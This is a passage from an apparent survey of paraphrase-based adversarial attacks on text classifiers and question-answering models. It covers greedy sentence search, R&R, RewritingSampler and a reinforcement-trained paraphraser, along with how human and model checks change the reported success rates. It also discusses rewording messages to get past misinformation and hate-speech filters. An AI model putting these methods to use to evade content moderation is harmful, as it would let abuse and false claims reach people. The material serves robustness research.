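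The negated sentence has all seven original words plus "not", so its cosine with the original is 7 / √(7 × 8) = 0.94. For the word-mover distance, one-eighth of the weight has to move a distance of 1.41 to "not", which gives 1.41 / 8 = 0.18. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Rewording | Cosine (higher is closer) | Word-mover distance (lower is closer) | Original entails rewording | Rewording entails original |
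|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.94 | 0.18 | No | No |
| Changed number | 0.97 | 0.09 | No | Yes |
| True paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.58 | Yes | Yes |

The true paraphrase has the lowest score on both similarity measures. Any threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the two false paraphrases, and raising the threshold would reject the true one first. All three sentences are fluent, so a fluency check would not separate them either. Only a check for entailment in both directions does. The changed number shows again why one direction is not enough, because a bridge that is safe for 90 cars is also safe for 20, but the reverse may not hold.

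Some versions of word-mover distance first remove common words, often including "not". Two sentences that differ only by "not" would then have a distance of exactly zero.

An added negation is harder to detect by cosine similarity in longer texts. In this simple model, adding "not" to a text of *n* different words gives a cosine of √(*n* / (*n* + 1)), which passes 0.98 once the text has 25 words. Modern encoders do more than average word vectors, and a negation should change the output more in those trained on contradictory sentence pairs. The table therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

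Whether a changed number matters depends on the task. Changing a film's length from 90 to 95 minutes in a review leaves the sentiment the same, but it changes the answer to a question about the film's length. None of these scores accounts for the task.

### What people say about the edits

The wording of the question strongly affects human ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked people whether they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed requiring an average of at least 4. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people judged each of 100 successful attacks. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". GeneticAttack, which also replaces words but searches with a genetic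 algorithm, averaged 2.70.

Jin and colleagues had reported better results for TextFooler. Their raters labelled 100 edited film-review sentences and 100 edited sentence pairs, and the labels matched those of the originals in 92% and 85% of cases, respectively. The two findings are compatible, because an edit can change the meaning without changing the label. "Gargantuan character interaction" doesn't mean the same as "Great character interaction", but someone choosing between positive and negative may still choose positive. For an attack on a sentiment classifier, the label is the right thing to check. Meaning matters more if the attacker also wants readers to understand the original message.

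Some edits are harder to defend as paraphrases. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive, but a reader might also judge the edited text positive.

Edits seem to preserve labels less often when the task compares two texts, because a small change to one can alter how they relate. *AdvExpander* (2020) had crowd workers judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates. Their accuracy was only 71.5% on pairs that TextFooler had edited, mostly because of bad synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". But Iyyer and colleagues found that back-translation preserved labels more often on sentence pairs than on reviews.

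Writing valid edits is difficult for people too. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to attack a classifier by changing words in film reviews under strict rules about validity. Independent raters found the edited reviews about as natural and grammatical as those produced by automatic attacks.

### Stricter checks and fewer successes

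Morris and colleagues next asked how well TextFooler would do if its checks matched human judgement. They kept its search but tightened its checks. A replacement word now needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, up from 0.5. The whole edited text needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. They based both thresholds on human ratings. They called the new attack TFAdjusted and ran both it and TextFooler against BERT.

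| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

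A strict threshold rejects good edits along with bad ones, as the true paraphrase about the bridge shows, so the fall of more than 70 points doesn't mean that more than 70% of TextFooler's successes were faulty. The threshold also accepts some bad edits. One of TFAdjusted's successes changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", which means something different. The lower rates are best read as what this search can achieve when people find the average edit acceptable.

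The threshold for single words reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it raised success on IMDB from 13.9% back to 87.1%, while removing the whole-text threshold raised it to 45.0% and removing the grammar check raised it to only 15.0%. This may be partly because the word vectors had been adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. An attacker who uses a language model to rewrite whole sentences can't apply the single-word threshold, because there is no list of swapped words to compare. Morris and colleagues tested only word replacement and left open how BERT would cope with paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

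Loose checks can also make one attack look better than another. Earlier papers had reported higher success for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but only because TextFooler accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same checks, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

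### Newer audits and model judges

Faulty edits were still a problem in 2024, when teams in the CheckThat! contest altered texts to fool misinformation classifiers without changing the message. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that only 11% of one team's adversarial texts preserved the meaning according to manual scoring. The texts averaged six sentences, and the scorers judged each text as a whole, so one wrong word could fail an otherwise faithful text. The team also checked a subset itself and found that about half of the texts contained new false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid", and that another 10% failed for other reasons. That would leave about 40% acceptable, so the result clearly depends on the standard applied. BLEURT, a trained similarity score, generally agreed with human judgments but was less sensitive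 to changes in meaning.

Some recent studies still rely on volunteers. In *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack limited to few queries, ten volunteers labeled the sentiment of 50 attacked reviews from each of two datasets. They labeled this attack's texts more accurately than those from four other attacks.

Other studies use language models as judges. Unlike a similarity score, a judge can take the task's rules into account, and it can check every candidate. In *S1-Evo* (2026), three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) checked 400 successful attacks and judged the original answer still correct in 96.75% of them on average. These attacks added misleading text without changing the original wording, so a high figure is less surprising than it would be for paraphrases. The judges agreed closely, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

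A human check of a model judge gives firmer evidence. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading cues that text classifiers rely on, uses a model to accept or reject small edits. A graduate-level reviewer looked at 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept their original label, including 49 of 50 for online comments and 45 of 50 for sentence pairs. Most errors were slight, such as a sentence that had contradicted another but, after the edit, neither contradicted nor supported it. The result rests on one reviewer and doesn't show how many good edits the model rejected.

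### Correcting the success rate

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test items correctly and a paraphrase attack flips 50 of the 80. The reported success rate is 50 / 80 = 62.5%, and accuracy under attack is 30%. Readers then check the 50 flipped texts and decide that 60% of them, or 30 texts, still deserve the original label. The other 20 count as failed attacks, as in the earlier example with ten items, so the corrected figures are

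success rate = 30 / 80 = 37.5%

accuracy under attack = (100 − 20 − 30) / 100 = 50%.

In general, the corrected success rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share of flips that preserve the label, here 0.625 × 0.6.

The same multiplication lowers the percentages of broken items that Iyyer and colleagues reported. On SST, SCPN's figure falls from 41.8% to about 32%, and back-translation's from 20.2% to about 14%. On SICK, they fall from 33.8% to 26% and from 20.4% to 17%. The adjusted figures are approximate because several of an item's ten paraphrases may have fooled the classifier, and only one of those has to be valid for the item to count as broken.

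Researchers usually check only a sample of the paraphrases, which adds uncertainty. If a large attack had a 62.5% success rate and readers judged that 15 of 25 sampled successes kept the original meaning, the 95% confidence interval for the share that keep the meaning would run from about 41% to 77%, so the corrected success rate could range from about 25% to 48%.

The correction also leaves out one kind of error. Among the 30 items that the attack failed to flip, some paraphrases may have changed the correct label while the classifier's prediction stayed the same. These predictions count as correct under the original key, although the classifier was overstable.

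### Why the flips need their own check

Correcting an attack's success rate using ratings of a random sample of paraphrases usually leaves the rate too high, because an attack that searches for flips also selects faulty paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases flip the output more often than faithful ones, since a good classifier should change its label when a rewording turns praise into criticism.

Suppose 90% of the paraphrases a program writes are faithful. The classifier changes its output on 5% of the faithful ones and on 60% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 paraphrases, that gives:

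| | Paraphrases | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 900 | 45 |
| Faulty | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 |

A random sample would suggest that 90% of the paraphrases are valid, but among the flips only 45 of 105 are, or 43%.

If the attack can try up to ten paraphrases per item, stopping at the first flip, and each attempt is independent, the reported success rate rises from 10.5% to 67%. Correcting that rate with the valid share of the random sample gives 60%. Correcting it with the valid share of the flips gives 29%, because extra attempts produce more flips, both valid and invalid, without raising the share that are valid.

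The results for back-translation fit this pattern. Workers judged that 17.7% of its ordinary outputs were not paraphrases, and that 31.9% of the outputs that fooled the SST classifier no longer had their original label. The comparison is loose, since the sentences came from different sources and the workers answered different questions. This pattern also means that the 94% in *UNMASK* shouldn't be applied to an attack, because the reviewer's sample came from edits that a judge had accepted, not from a search for edits that change the classifier's prediction. *S1-Evo* did sample successful attacks. *LBA* drew its reviews at random, so the readers' accuracy describes successful attacks only if all 50 texts fooled the classifier.

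Having a reader check paraphrases only after the attack can also make the classifier look more robust than it is. In the invented example, the search stops when a faulty paraphrase flips the output, even though a faithful one further down the list might also flip it. If a reader or a reliable judge rejected faulty flips during the search and the search continued, the attack would find a valid flip for 37% of items instead of 29%.

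## Searching for a paraphrase that changes a classifier's label

An attacker with several rewordings of each sentence still has to choose which ones to combine. A long text has too many combinations to try them all, so attacks differ mainly in how they search and how much feedback they get from the classifier.

### Choosing at most *m* replacements

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018), Lei and colleagues set out the problem for a text made of *n* parts, which can be words or sentences. Each part has a short list of replacements, and the attacker may replace at most *m* parts. If *C*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for

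max *C*(*x*′), over all texts *x*′ that differ from *x* in at most *m* parts.

They also express this as a choice of which parts to edit. For any set *S* of parts, *f*(*S*) is the highest value of *C* the attacker can reach by replacing only parts in *S*. The attacker wants the set of at most *m* parts with the highest *f*(*S*).

In a text of 20 sentences with 15 paraphrases each, there are about 245 million ways to replace exactly four sentences. Lei and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as texts get longer. A greedy search makes the single replacement that helps most at each step. For the same text, it needs at most 300 trials per replacement, or 1,200 for all four.

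### A greedy search on three sentences

The attack edits sentences first and words second:

1. Generate up to 15 paraphrases of each sentence and drop any that a word-mover score rates as too different from the original.
2. Try each remaining paraphrase in the text and keep the one that raises *C* the most.
3. Repeat step 2 on the edited text until *C* passes 0.7 or the attack has used up its budget of sentences.
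4. If *C* is still too low, start replacing single words.

Take an invented hotel review that a classifier labels negative, giving "positive" a probability of only 0.05:

- **Sentence 1:** "The room was dirty."
- **Sentence 2:** "Nobody answered when we called the front desk."
- **Sentence 3:** "We won't be staying here again."

The attacker may reword two sentences and has two paraphrases of each. The table gives the probability of "positive" after each replacement.

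| Paraphrase | First round | Second round, with 3a in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. "It was a dirty room." | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 1b. "Our room had not been cleaned." | 0.24 | **0.52** |
| 2a. "When we called the front desk, nobody answered." | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 2b. "Our calls to the front desk went unanswered." | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 3a. "This was our last stay here." | **0.35** | already chosen |
| 3b. "We will stay somewhere else next time." | 0.27 | not needed |

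The search picks 3a, then 1b, and ends at 0.52. The classifier now labels the review positive, although any reader would still call it negative. Since 0.52 is below 0.7 and the sentence budget is used up, the attack would move on to changing individual words.

Suppose that 1b and 2b together would have given 0.74. This could happen if either "dirty" or "nobody" is enough to keep the classifier's confidence in the negative label fairly high, so that replacing only one has little effect. The greedy search never tries this pair because 3a looked better in the first round. Leave-one-out scores fail for the same reason when a review repeats a complaint. Trying every combination would have found the pair after at most 18 edited texts, compared with 10 for the greedy search, but this is practical only because the review is so short.

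The example follows the usual greedy order. The listing in *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, the version of the paper submitted to the MLSys conference, instead puts the selection step inside the loop over sentences. Read literally, that listing could reword every sentence in one pass before checking the budget again.

The sentence search needs only the classifier's probabilities, but the word search is white-box. The word search uses gradient size to pick the five most influential words, tries their replacements in combination, keeps the best result and repeats. Testing several words together helps it find pairs like 1b and 2b, but with 15 replacements for each of the five words, one round would compare about a million texts, though the checks on meaning and fluency may leave far fewer. Lei and colleagues don't use gradients for sentences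 because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words, so the gradients no longer correspond to the words in the new text.

### What the 1 − 1/*e* guarantee covers

A greedy search does well when replacements have diminishing returns, meaning that each one helps less when the attacker has already made others. A set function with this property is submodular. Formally, for any sets *A* and *B* with *A* contained in *B*, and any part *i* outside *B*,

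*f*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*B*).

The hotel review is a counterexample to this rule. Rewording sentence 2 alone raises the probability of "positive" by 0.12, from 0.05 to 0.17. If the attacker has already reworded sentence 1, rewording sentence 2 raises the probability by 0.50, from 0.24 to 0.74.

If *f* is submodular and never falls when the attacker may edit more parts, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This doesn't guarantee a changed label. If the best edit within the budget gives the wrong label a probability of 0.75, the greedy search is only guaranteed to reach about 0.47, which is too low to change the label in a task with two labels.

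Lei and colleagues argue that *f* is submodular for simplified versions of two kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network, which applies pattern detectors to short windows of words and keeps each detector's highest response. Their proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the weights on the responses are never negative, and that the attacker uses only replacements that raise the responses. Keeping only the highest response can produce diminishing returns, because a window's response adds nothing if another window already has a stronger one.

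These conditions don't seem sufficient if a window holds more than one word. For example, a detector's response might be 1.5 in one window and 0 in another, where replacing either of two words would add 1. Replacing only one of them leaves the highest response at 1.5, but replacing both raises it to 2, so the second replacement helps more than the first.

The other network is recurrent and carries a single number from word to word. Its weights must be positive, and the slope of its activation function must never increase as the input grows. Common activation functions such as the sigmoid don't meet this condition for all inputs.

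The networks that Lei and colleagues attacked fall outside these limits. Their LSTM had 512 hidden units instead of one. Ordinary training doesn't keep a convolutional network's weights non-negative, and theirs also used dropout, which randomly switches off units, during the attack. The proofs also assume that a replacement swaps one word vector for another in the same position, so they don't cover a reworded sentence of a different length. The guarantee is therefore a reason to expect greedy search to work reasonably well, but the evidence that it did comes from the experiments.

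### Results on news, spam and reviews

Lei and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect fake news articles, filter spam, and label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The attack could replace up to 20% of the words. It could also reword up to 20% of the sentences in news articles and reviews, and up to 60% in emails.

| Task | LSTM, original | LSTM, under attack | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, under attack |
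|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.3% | 16.5% | 93.1% | 35.4% |
| Spam | 99.7% | 31.1% | 99.1% | 48.6% |
| Yelp | 96.4% | 30.0% | 93.6% | 23.1% |

On texts the LSTM had originally classified correctly, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time for news and 69% for the other two tasks. The constraints were looser for spam, with a larger sentence budget and no fluency check. Lei and colleagues turned off the check because the emails contained so many corrupted words that their language model was of little use.

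They also ran an earlier greedy attack that replaces only words, using the same word lists and allowing up to 50% of the words to change. The joint attack on sentences and words lowered accuracy further in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 35 points for the convolutional network on news. In the sixth, the LSTM on Yelp, accuracy was 30.0% under the joint attack and 29.2% under the earlier one.

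Part of this advantage came from the better word search. Lei and colleagues compared the word searches on the convolutional network, without sentence paraphrasing and with the same 20% budget. Their search succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, against 28.4% for the earlier greedy search, and took about a fifth of the time. They suggest that changing one word at a time has too small an effect to stand out from the noise that dropout adds.

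That experiment also gives a rough estimate of what sentence paraphrasing added. The accuracies in the middle column follow from the success rates if those rates are shares of the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Task | Accuracy, words only (implied) | Accuracy, sentences and words |
|---|---|---|
| News | 51% | 35.4% |
| Spam | 54% | 48.6% |
| Yelp | 41% | 23.1% |

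Rewording sentences lowered accuracy by roughly another 15 to 18 points on news and reviews but only about 6 on spam, despite the larger budget there. It helped most when the attack could change few words. Against the LSTM on Yelp, changing up to 10% of the words succeeded on about 5% of reviews. Rewording up to 60% of the sentences before changing words raised the success rate to almost 60%, though this sentence budget was three times the one in the main results.

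Rewording one sentence reversed an LSTM's label for a customer's long, affectionate review of a dog groomer. The LSTM first classified the review as positive with complete confidence. After the attack changed a remark about prices to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", the LSTM classified the review as negative, again with complete confidence. The new sentence is clumsy, but it still praises the price, and the rest of the review is unchanged.

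The spam example is less like a real attack because an email about programming in R went from non-spam to spam, and a spammer would want the reverse. Accuracy under attack counts label changes in both directions, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would get spam past the filter.

### What five readers made of the attacked texts

Lei and colleagues asked five people to label 60 texts, half original and half attacked, and took the majority label for each. The readers also rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a human wrote each text.

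| Task | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, attacked | Human-written rating, original | Human-written rating, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Spam | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

Readers labelled 70% of the original news articles correctly and 50% of the attacked ones. Guessing would also give about 50%, so this result doesn't show that the attack changed the correct label of half the articles. If the three tasks had equal shares of the texts, each percentage rests on ten texts, and the difference is two articles. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 40% to 89% for the originals and from 24% to 76% for the attacked articles, so the result is compatible with anything from no damage to a great deal.

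A larger group of readers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because readers often can't tell from an article's wording whether it is true. Showing readers both versions and asking whether they report the same facts would be more useful for this task. The Yelp result is better evidence because people can judge sentiment from the text, but it covers only ten reviews. The ratings of human authorship aren't very informative, because the readers doubted that people had written even the genuine Yelp reviews, which averaged 1.93.

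### Sampling whole sentences

*Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) describes RewritingSampler, which writes new paraphrases during the attack instead of searching a fixed list. It masks one position in the text and uses BERT to predict which words could go there. It then multiplies BERT's probability for each word by a weight, which is higher if the word keeps the sum of the text's word vectors close to the original's. The program draws a word at random according to these weighted probabilities and moves to another position. After many steps, the sentence may have a different structure.

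For example, "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" became "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and a BERT classifier changed its label from world news to business. Replacing individual words with synonyms would not produce this sentence, because "Turkey" and "EU" swap places.

On a dataset of short news items with four topic labels, the sampler produced up to 100 versions of each item. Xu and colleagues compared it with the word-replacement attack TextFooler, using BERT classifiers. They applied the same two checks to the texts from both attacks and discarded those that failed. The strict version of the checks required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between summed word vectors and let perplexity at most double. The loose version required a similarity of at least 0.90 and let perplexity rise at most fivefold.

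| Dataset | TextFooler, strict | RewritingSampler, strict | TextFooler, loose | RewritingSampler, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 84.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 49.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 60.1% | 60.7% | 38.7% | 26.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 49.1% | 23.5% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| IMDB reviews | 26.7% | 22.2% | 15.0% | 14.2% |

The figures are accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. For news topics, each RewritingSampler figure comes from the best of three settings. RewritingSampler did better in seven of the eight comparisons. It also did better when the classifier had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, although the similarity thresholds for that task were lower.

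The comparison favours RewritingSampler in one respect. The sampler chooses words partly by their effect on the summed word vectors, and the check uses the same kind of vectors. TextFooler uses a different similarity measure, and the researchers applied the check only after it had finished, so it may have stopped at an edit that failed the check when it could have found one that passed.

A larger concern is whether the edits preserve the meaning of the text. Summed word vectors ignore word order and are poor at catching changed numbers, and some of the published examples contain these errors. One edit changed an American football score from 34–31 to 21–22. Another turned the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive into a software maker, and the classifier switched from business to technology, which may be the correct label for the edited text. A negative film review said that intelligent viewers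 wouldn't accept what the film was selling. The edited version began by calling the film "rather intelligent", and the classifier labelled it positive.

The attack's design makes such errors more likely. For each class, Xu and colleagues trained a separate BERT language model on texts from all the other classes, to make the rewritten texts more likely to fool the classifier. A model trained on every kind of news except business news tends to suggest words from other topics. Those words push the classifier towards the wrong label, but they may also change which label a reader would choose. The paper reports no human check of the labels, so its accuracies under attack can't be corrected for edits that changed the right answer.

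### Undoing changes that don't help

R&R, short for "rewrite and rollback", grew out of RewritingSampler. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2022), in *R&R*, add a score that can reject a rewrite and a step that undoes unnecessary edits. A round works as follows:

1. Mask three neighbouring words and sample replacements for them, using two, three or four words.
2. Score the new sentence for fluency, similarity and effect on the classifier.
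3. Accept it if the score rises. If the score falls, accept it with a probability that depends on the size of the fall.
4. After every ten rewrites, take the sentences that already fool the classifier and restore their original words one at a time, as long as the classifier stays fooled.

The score is a sum of three penalties, each of which is zero once the sentence meets its target:

score = 5 × min(1 − perplexity ratio, 0) + 20 × min(similarity − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(log *p*(best wrong label) − log *p*(right label), 0).

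The perplexity ratio is the new sentence's perplexity divided by the original's. For example, a sentence with 10% higher perplexity than the original, a similarity of 0.93, and probabilities of 0.6 for the right label and 0.4 for the wrong one scores −0.5 − 0.4 − 0.81 = −1.71. If the next rewrite changes only the similarity, lowering it to 0.91, the score falls by 0.4, and R&R accepts the rewrite with probability exp(−0.4), or 67%.

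Accepting a slightly worse sentence lets the search find the best pair of edits in the hotel review, which began with one that looked weak. When Xu and colleagues allowed only rewrites that raised the score, the attack succeeded less often. If the search had reworded all three sentences of the review, the rollback step could restore the third, because 1b and 2b are enough to change the label. This brings the text closer to the original and leaves more room for later changes. Removing rollback also weakened the attack, and rolling back once at the end worked less well than doing so repeatedly.

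Xu and colleagues compared R&R with TextFooler and with CLARE, which has a language model replace one masked word at a time. All three attacked the same BERT classifiers, and an edited sentence counted only if its embedding similarity to the original was above 0.95. For each sentence in a sample of the edited texts, two crowd workers judged whether it still belonged to its original class. The table gives the reported success rate, then that rate multiplied by the share of the workers' labels that matched the original class.

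| Dataset | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 16.8% → 15% | 28.8% → 27% | 54.1% → 54% |
| Film-review sentences | 26.0% → 24% | 48.4% → 36% | 63.4% → 54% |
| Question types | 1.8% → 2% | 2.5% → 2% | 10.8% → 10% |
| Hate speech | 30.6% → 14% | 31.0% → 25% | 55.3% → 42% |

The corrected figures are approximate because the workers' "not sure" answers counted as half a match and the calculation assumes that the sampled texts were typical of the attacks on BERT. R&R still leads on every dataset. Its score targets a similarity of 0.95, measured with the same encoder that the test used. This should help it at that threshold, but Xu and colleagues found that it also did better at most other thresholds.

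TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on the checks its paraphrases must pass. It succeeded on 26.0% of film-review sentences here, but on 86.6% when Morris and colleagues ran it with its own looser checks. Success rates from separate papers are therefore weak evidence of which search is better.

R&R's edits also vary in quality. In the review "don't be fooled by the impressive cast list", it changed "the" to "this", and BERT's label switched from negative to positive, which is clearly a mistake. In a news item about a DNA analyst, it changed "private lab" to "bio testing company", and the label moved from technology to business, which a reader could defend. Most R&R texts kept their true label, but many did not fully keep their meaning. Workers rated agreement in meaning from 1 to 5, and only the news-topic texts, at 4.12, reached the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed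 as a minimum.

R&R's higher quality requires more time and queries. An attack on a film-review sentence took R&R 15.8 seconds on average, CLARE 14.4 seconds and TextFooler 0.45 seconds. R&R rewrites 50 copies of a sentence up to 200 times each and needs the classifier's probabilities for every new version. It could therefore submit up to 10,000 texts, not counting those from the rollback steps, though it stops early once half the copies fool the classifier. Jin and colleagues reported an average of 166 queries for TextFooler on similar sentences. R&R would be much harder to use against an online service that limits or charges for queries.

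### What class probabilities add

Both the greedy search and R&R use the classifier's probabilities after each edit. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, point out that earlier black-box sentence-level attacks used only the predicted label or no feedback at all, even though many classifiers return probabilities, which make attacks stronger. They developed a search that uses these probabilities and tested whether the gain justified the extra effort.

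In the first round on the hotel review, every paraphrase leaves the classifier's label at "negative". An attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities can tell that 3a came closest to changing the label and build on it. With labels alone, the six results look the same, so the attacker has to guess which one to keep or test pairs blindly. Blind testing would soon succeed here, because the classifier would label at least two of the 12 possible pairs positive. But a text of 20 sentences with 15 paraphrases each has 42,750 pairs.

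An attacker can use the classifier's probabilities to guide word replacements more easily than sentence paraphrases. When changing one word, the attacker can compare a few close alternatives in the same position. A new paraphrase may differ from the last one in many words, so the attacker can't tell which change caused a rise in probability. Greedy search avoids this problem by treating each paraphrase as a single unit, while R&R changes a few words at a time.

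### Training a paraphraser to attack

The methods so far start a new search for every text. A paraphraser trained on the classifier's mistakes can instead learn which rewordings tend to work and write them directly. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, do this with TPRL (targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning). They first train FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, on pairs of paraphrases that differ in wording and word order. The model then paraphrases texts from the classifier's task and receives a reward for each paraphrase, and training makes high-reward rewordings more likely.

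The reward has two parts with equal weight:

reward = 0.5 × (1 − *p*(right label)) + 0.5 × mutual implication.

The first part grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right label. Mutual implication is the average of two scores from an entailment model, one for whether the original entails the paraphrase and one for the reverse. Kassem and Saad prefer it to BERTScore, which rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar although they name different products. A further penalty discourages the paraphraser from moving too far from its behaviour before this stage, which helps keep the text coherent.

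Because the reward adds its two parts, a paraphraser can make up for lost meaning by confusing the classifier more. These invented cases show how:

| Paraphrase | *p*(right label) | Mutual implication | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, classifier hardly affected | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.515 |
| Faithful, classifier fooled | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Leaves out a key fact, classifier fooled | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
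| Reverses the meaning, classifier "fooled" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.500 |

A faithful paraphrase that changes the classifier's label scores highest. If the paraphraser can't find one, it scores higher by leaving out a fact than by writing a faithful paraphrase that doesn't change the label. Even completely reversing the meaning scores almost as high as a faithful paraphrase that leaves the label unchanged.

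When Kassem and Saad later choose texts for retraining a classifier, they discard those with a mutual implication (the average of the entailment scores in both directions) below 50%. This removes paraphrases that reverse the original's meaning but may keep those that omit part of it. If a paraphrase only omits something, the original entails it but not vice versa, so an ideal entailment model would score the two directions 1 and 0, which average exactly 50%. If the reward were zero unless both directions scored high, the paraphraser couldn't gain reward by sacrificing entailment. But it would also get less guidance early in training, when few of its outputs would meet that condition.

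Training the paraphraser requires the classifier's probabilities for many texts, but once trained, it can write an attack without querying the classifier. Kassem and Saad report that a paraphraser trained against one classifier also works against others for the same dataset. An attacker could therefore train it on their own classifier and use it on one they can't query freely. Success would depend on how similar the two classifiers' mistakes are.

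### Misinformation, hate speech and larger models

People who spread false claims or abuse have a reason to reword a message until a filter accepts it. But an edit that removes the false claim or the insult is useless to them, even if it changes the filter's label.

Xu and colleagues tested R&R on a fake-news dataset, using only the first sentence of each article. BERT classified 81.2% of the originals correctly. R&R succeeded on 57.0% of those, which implies an accuracy under attack of about 35%, and CLARE succeeded on 48.9%. Xu and colleagues didn't ask crowd workers to check the labels because they considered the task too hard. Lei and colleagues' study supports that view, since its readers labelled 70% of the original articles correctly. The workers did rate whether R&R's texts kept the original meaning, and the average was 3.81 out of 5, between "not sure" and "agree". Some of R&R's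 successes may therefore have changed what the article claimed.

The same problem arose in the CheckThat! contest, where many of one team's altered texts contained new false information. If a rewritten claim is false in a new way, "misinformation" may still be the right label, so a classifier that drops it has made a mistake, but the attacker hasn't got the original claim past the filter. A study of this task needs to count such mistakes separately from cases where the original claim gets through.

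In the hate-speech dataset, people can judge the label from the text. R&R changed "your rock" to "the rock" in an insult telling someone to go back under it, and BERT's label changed from toxic to harmless. The text is still an insult, so BERT's new label is wrong. The workers judged that about three-quarters of R&R's texts kept their label, compared with fewer than half of TextFooler's. Without these judgments, TextFooler and CLARE would look about equally effective, at 30.6% and 31.0%.

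A larger classifier was not clearly safer, and the task seems to matter at least as much as the size of the model. Against RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, R&R succeeded on 59.6% of fake-news items and 55.7% of hate-speech items, slightly more than against BERT. On news topics, it succeeded less often against RoBERTa-large (41.2%) than against BERT (54.1%). FastText, a much simpler classifier, was the easiest target on fake news at 76.4% but the hardest on news topics at 37.8%.

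These classifiers are far smaller than current large language models, so their failure rates can't be applied to a language model prompted to act as a classifier. Such a model may return only a label, without the probabilities that greedy search and R&R rely on, and each query may cost money. PromptAttack's plain instruction to paraphrase seldom fooled GPT-3.5 without example edits. But that attack asked directly for a rewording instead of using the classifier's probabilities to build one, so its low success rate leaves open how GPT-3.5 would have fared against a longer search. The same question applies to detectors of machine-written text, which are also classifiers and which paraphrasing can mislead.

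## Paraphrasing the question or the passage in question answering

A text classifier gives an attacker one text to paraphrase, while a question-answering model usually gives them two, the question and the passage. Paraphrasing the question leaves the evidence in the passage intact, so the main risk is a slight change in the question's meaning. If the attacker paraphrases the passage instead, the new wording can leave out the fact that answers the question, which has the same effect as deleting it.

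### Common words swapped by hand

Blohm and colleagues tested mild paraphrases of MovieQA questions. They went through the 106 most frequent words in the validation questions and wrote 51 substitution rules, each replacing one or two words, as in "buddy" for "friend". They accepted a rule only if it preserved the meaning and grammar wherever the words occurred. The rules changed 25% of the questions, or about 490 of the 1,958.

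| Ensemble | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, after substitution | Fall, all questions | Implied fall, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 82.58% | 81.72% | 0.86 points | 3.4 points |
| LSTM | 84.37% | 83.76% | 0.61 points | 2.4 points |
| Both combined | 84.78% | 84.27% | 0.51 points | 2.0 points |

The published drops are all below one point partly because three-quarters of the questions stayed the same. The last column divides each drop by 0.25 to estimate the drop on the changed questions. For the CNN ensemble, the estimate is 3.4 points, a net loss of about 17 correct answers on 490 changed questions. The rules may have turned more than 17 right answers wrong, because they may also have turned some wrong answers right.

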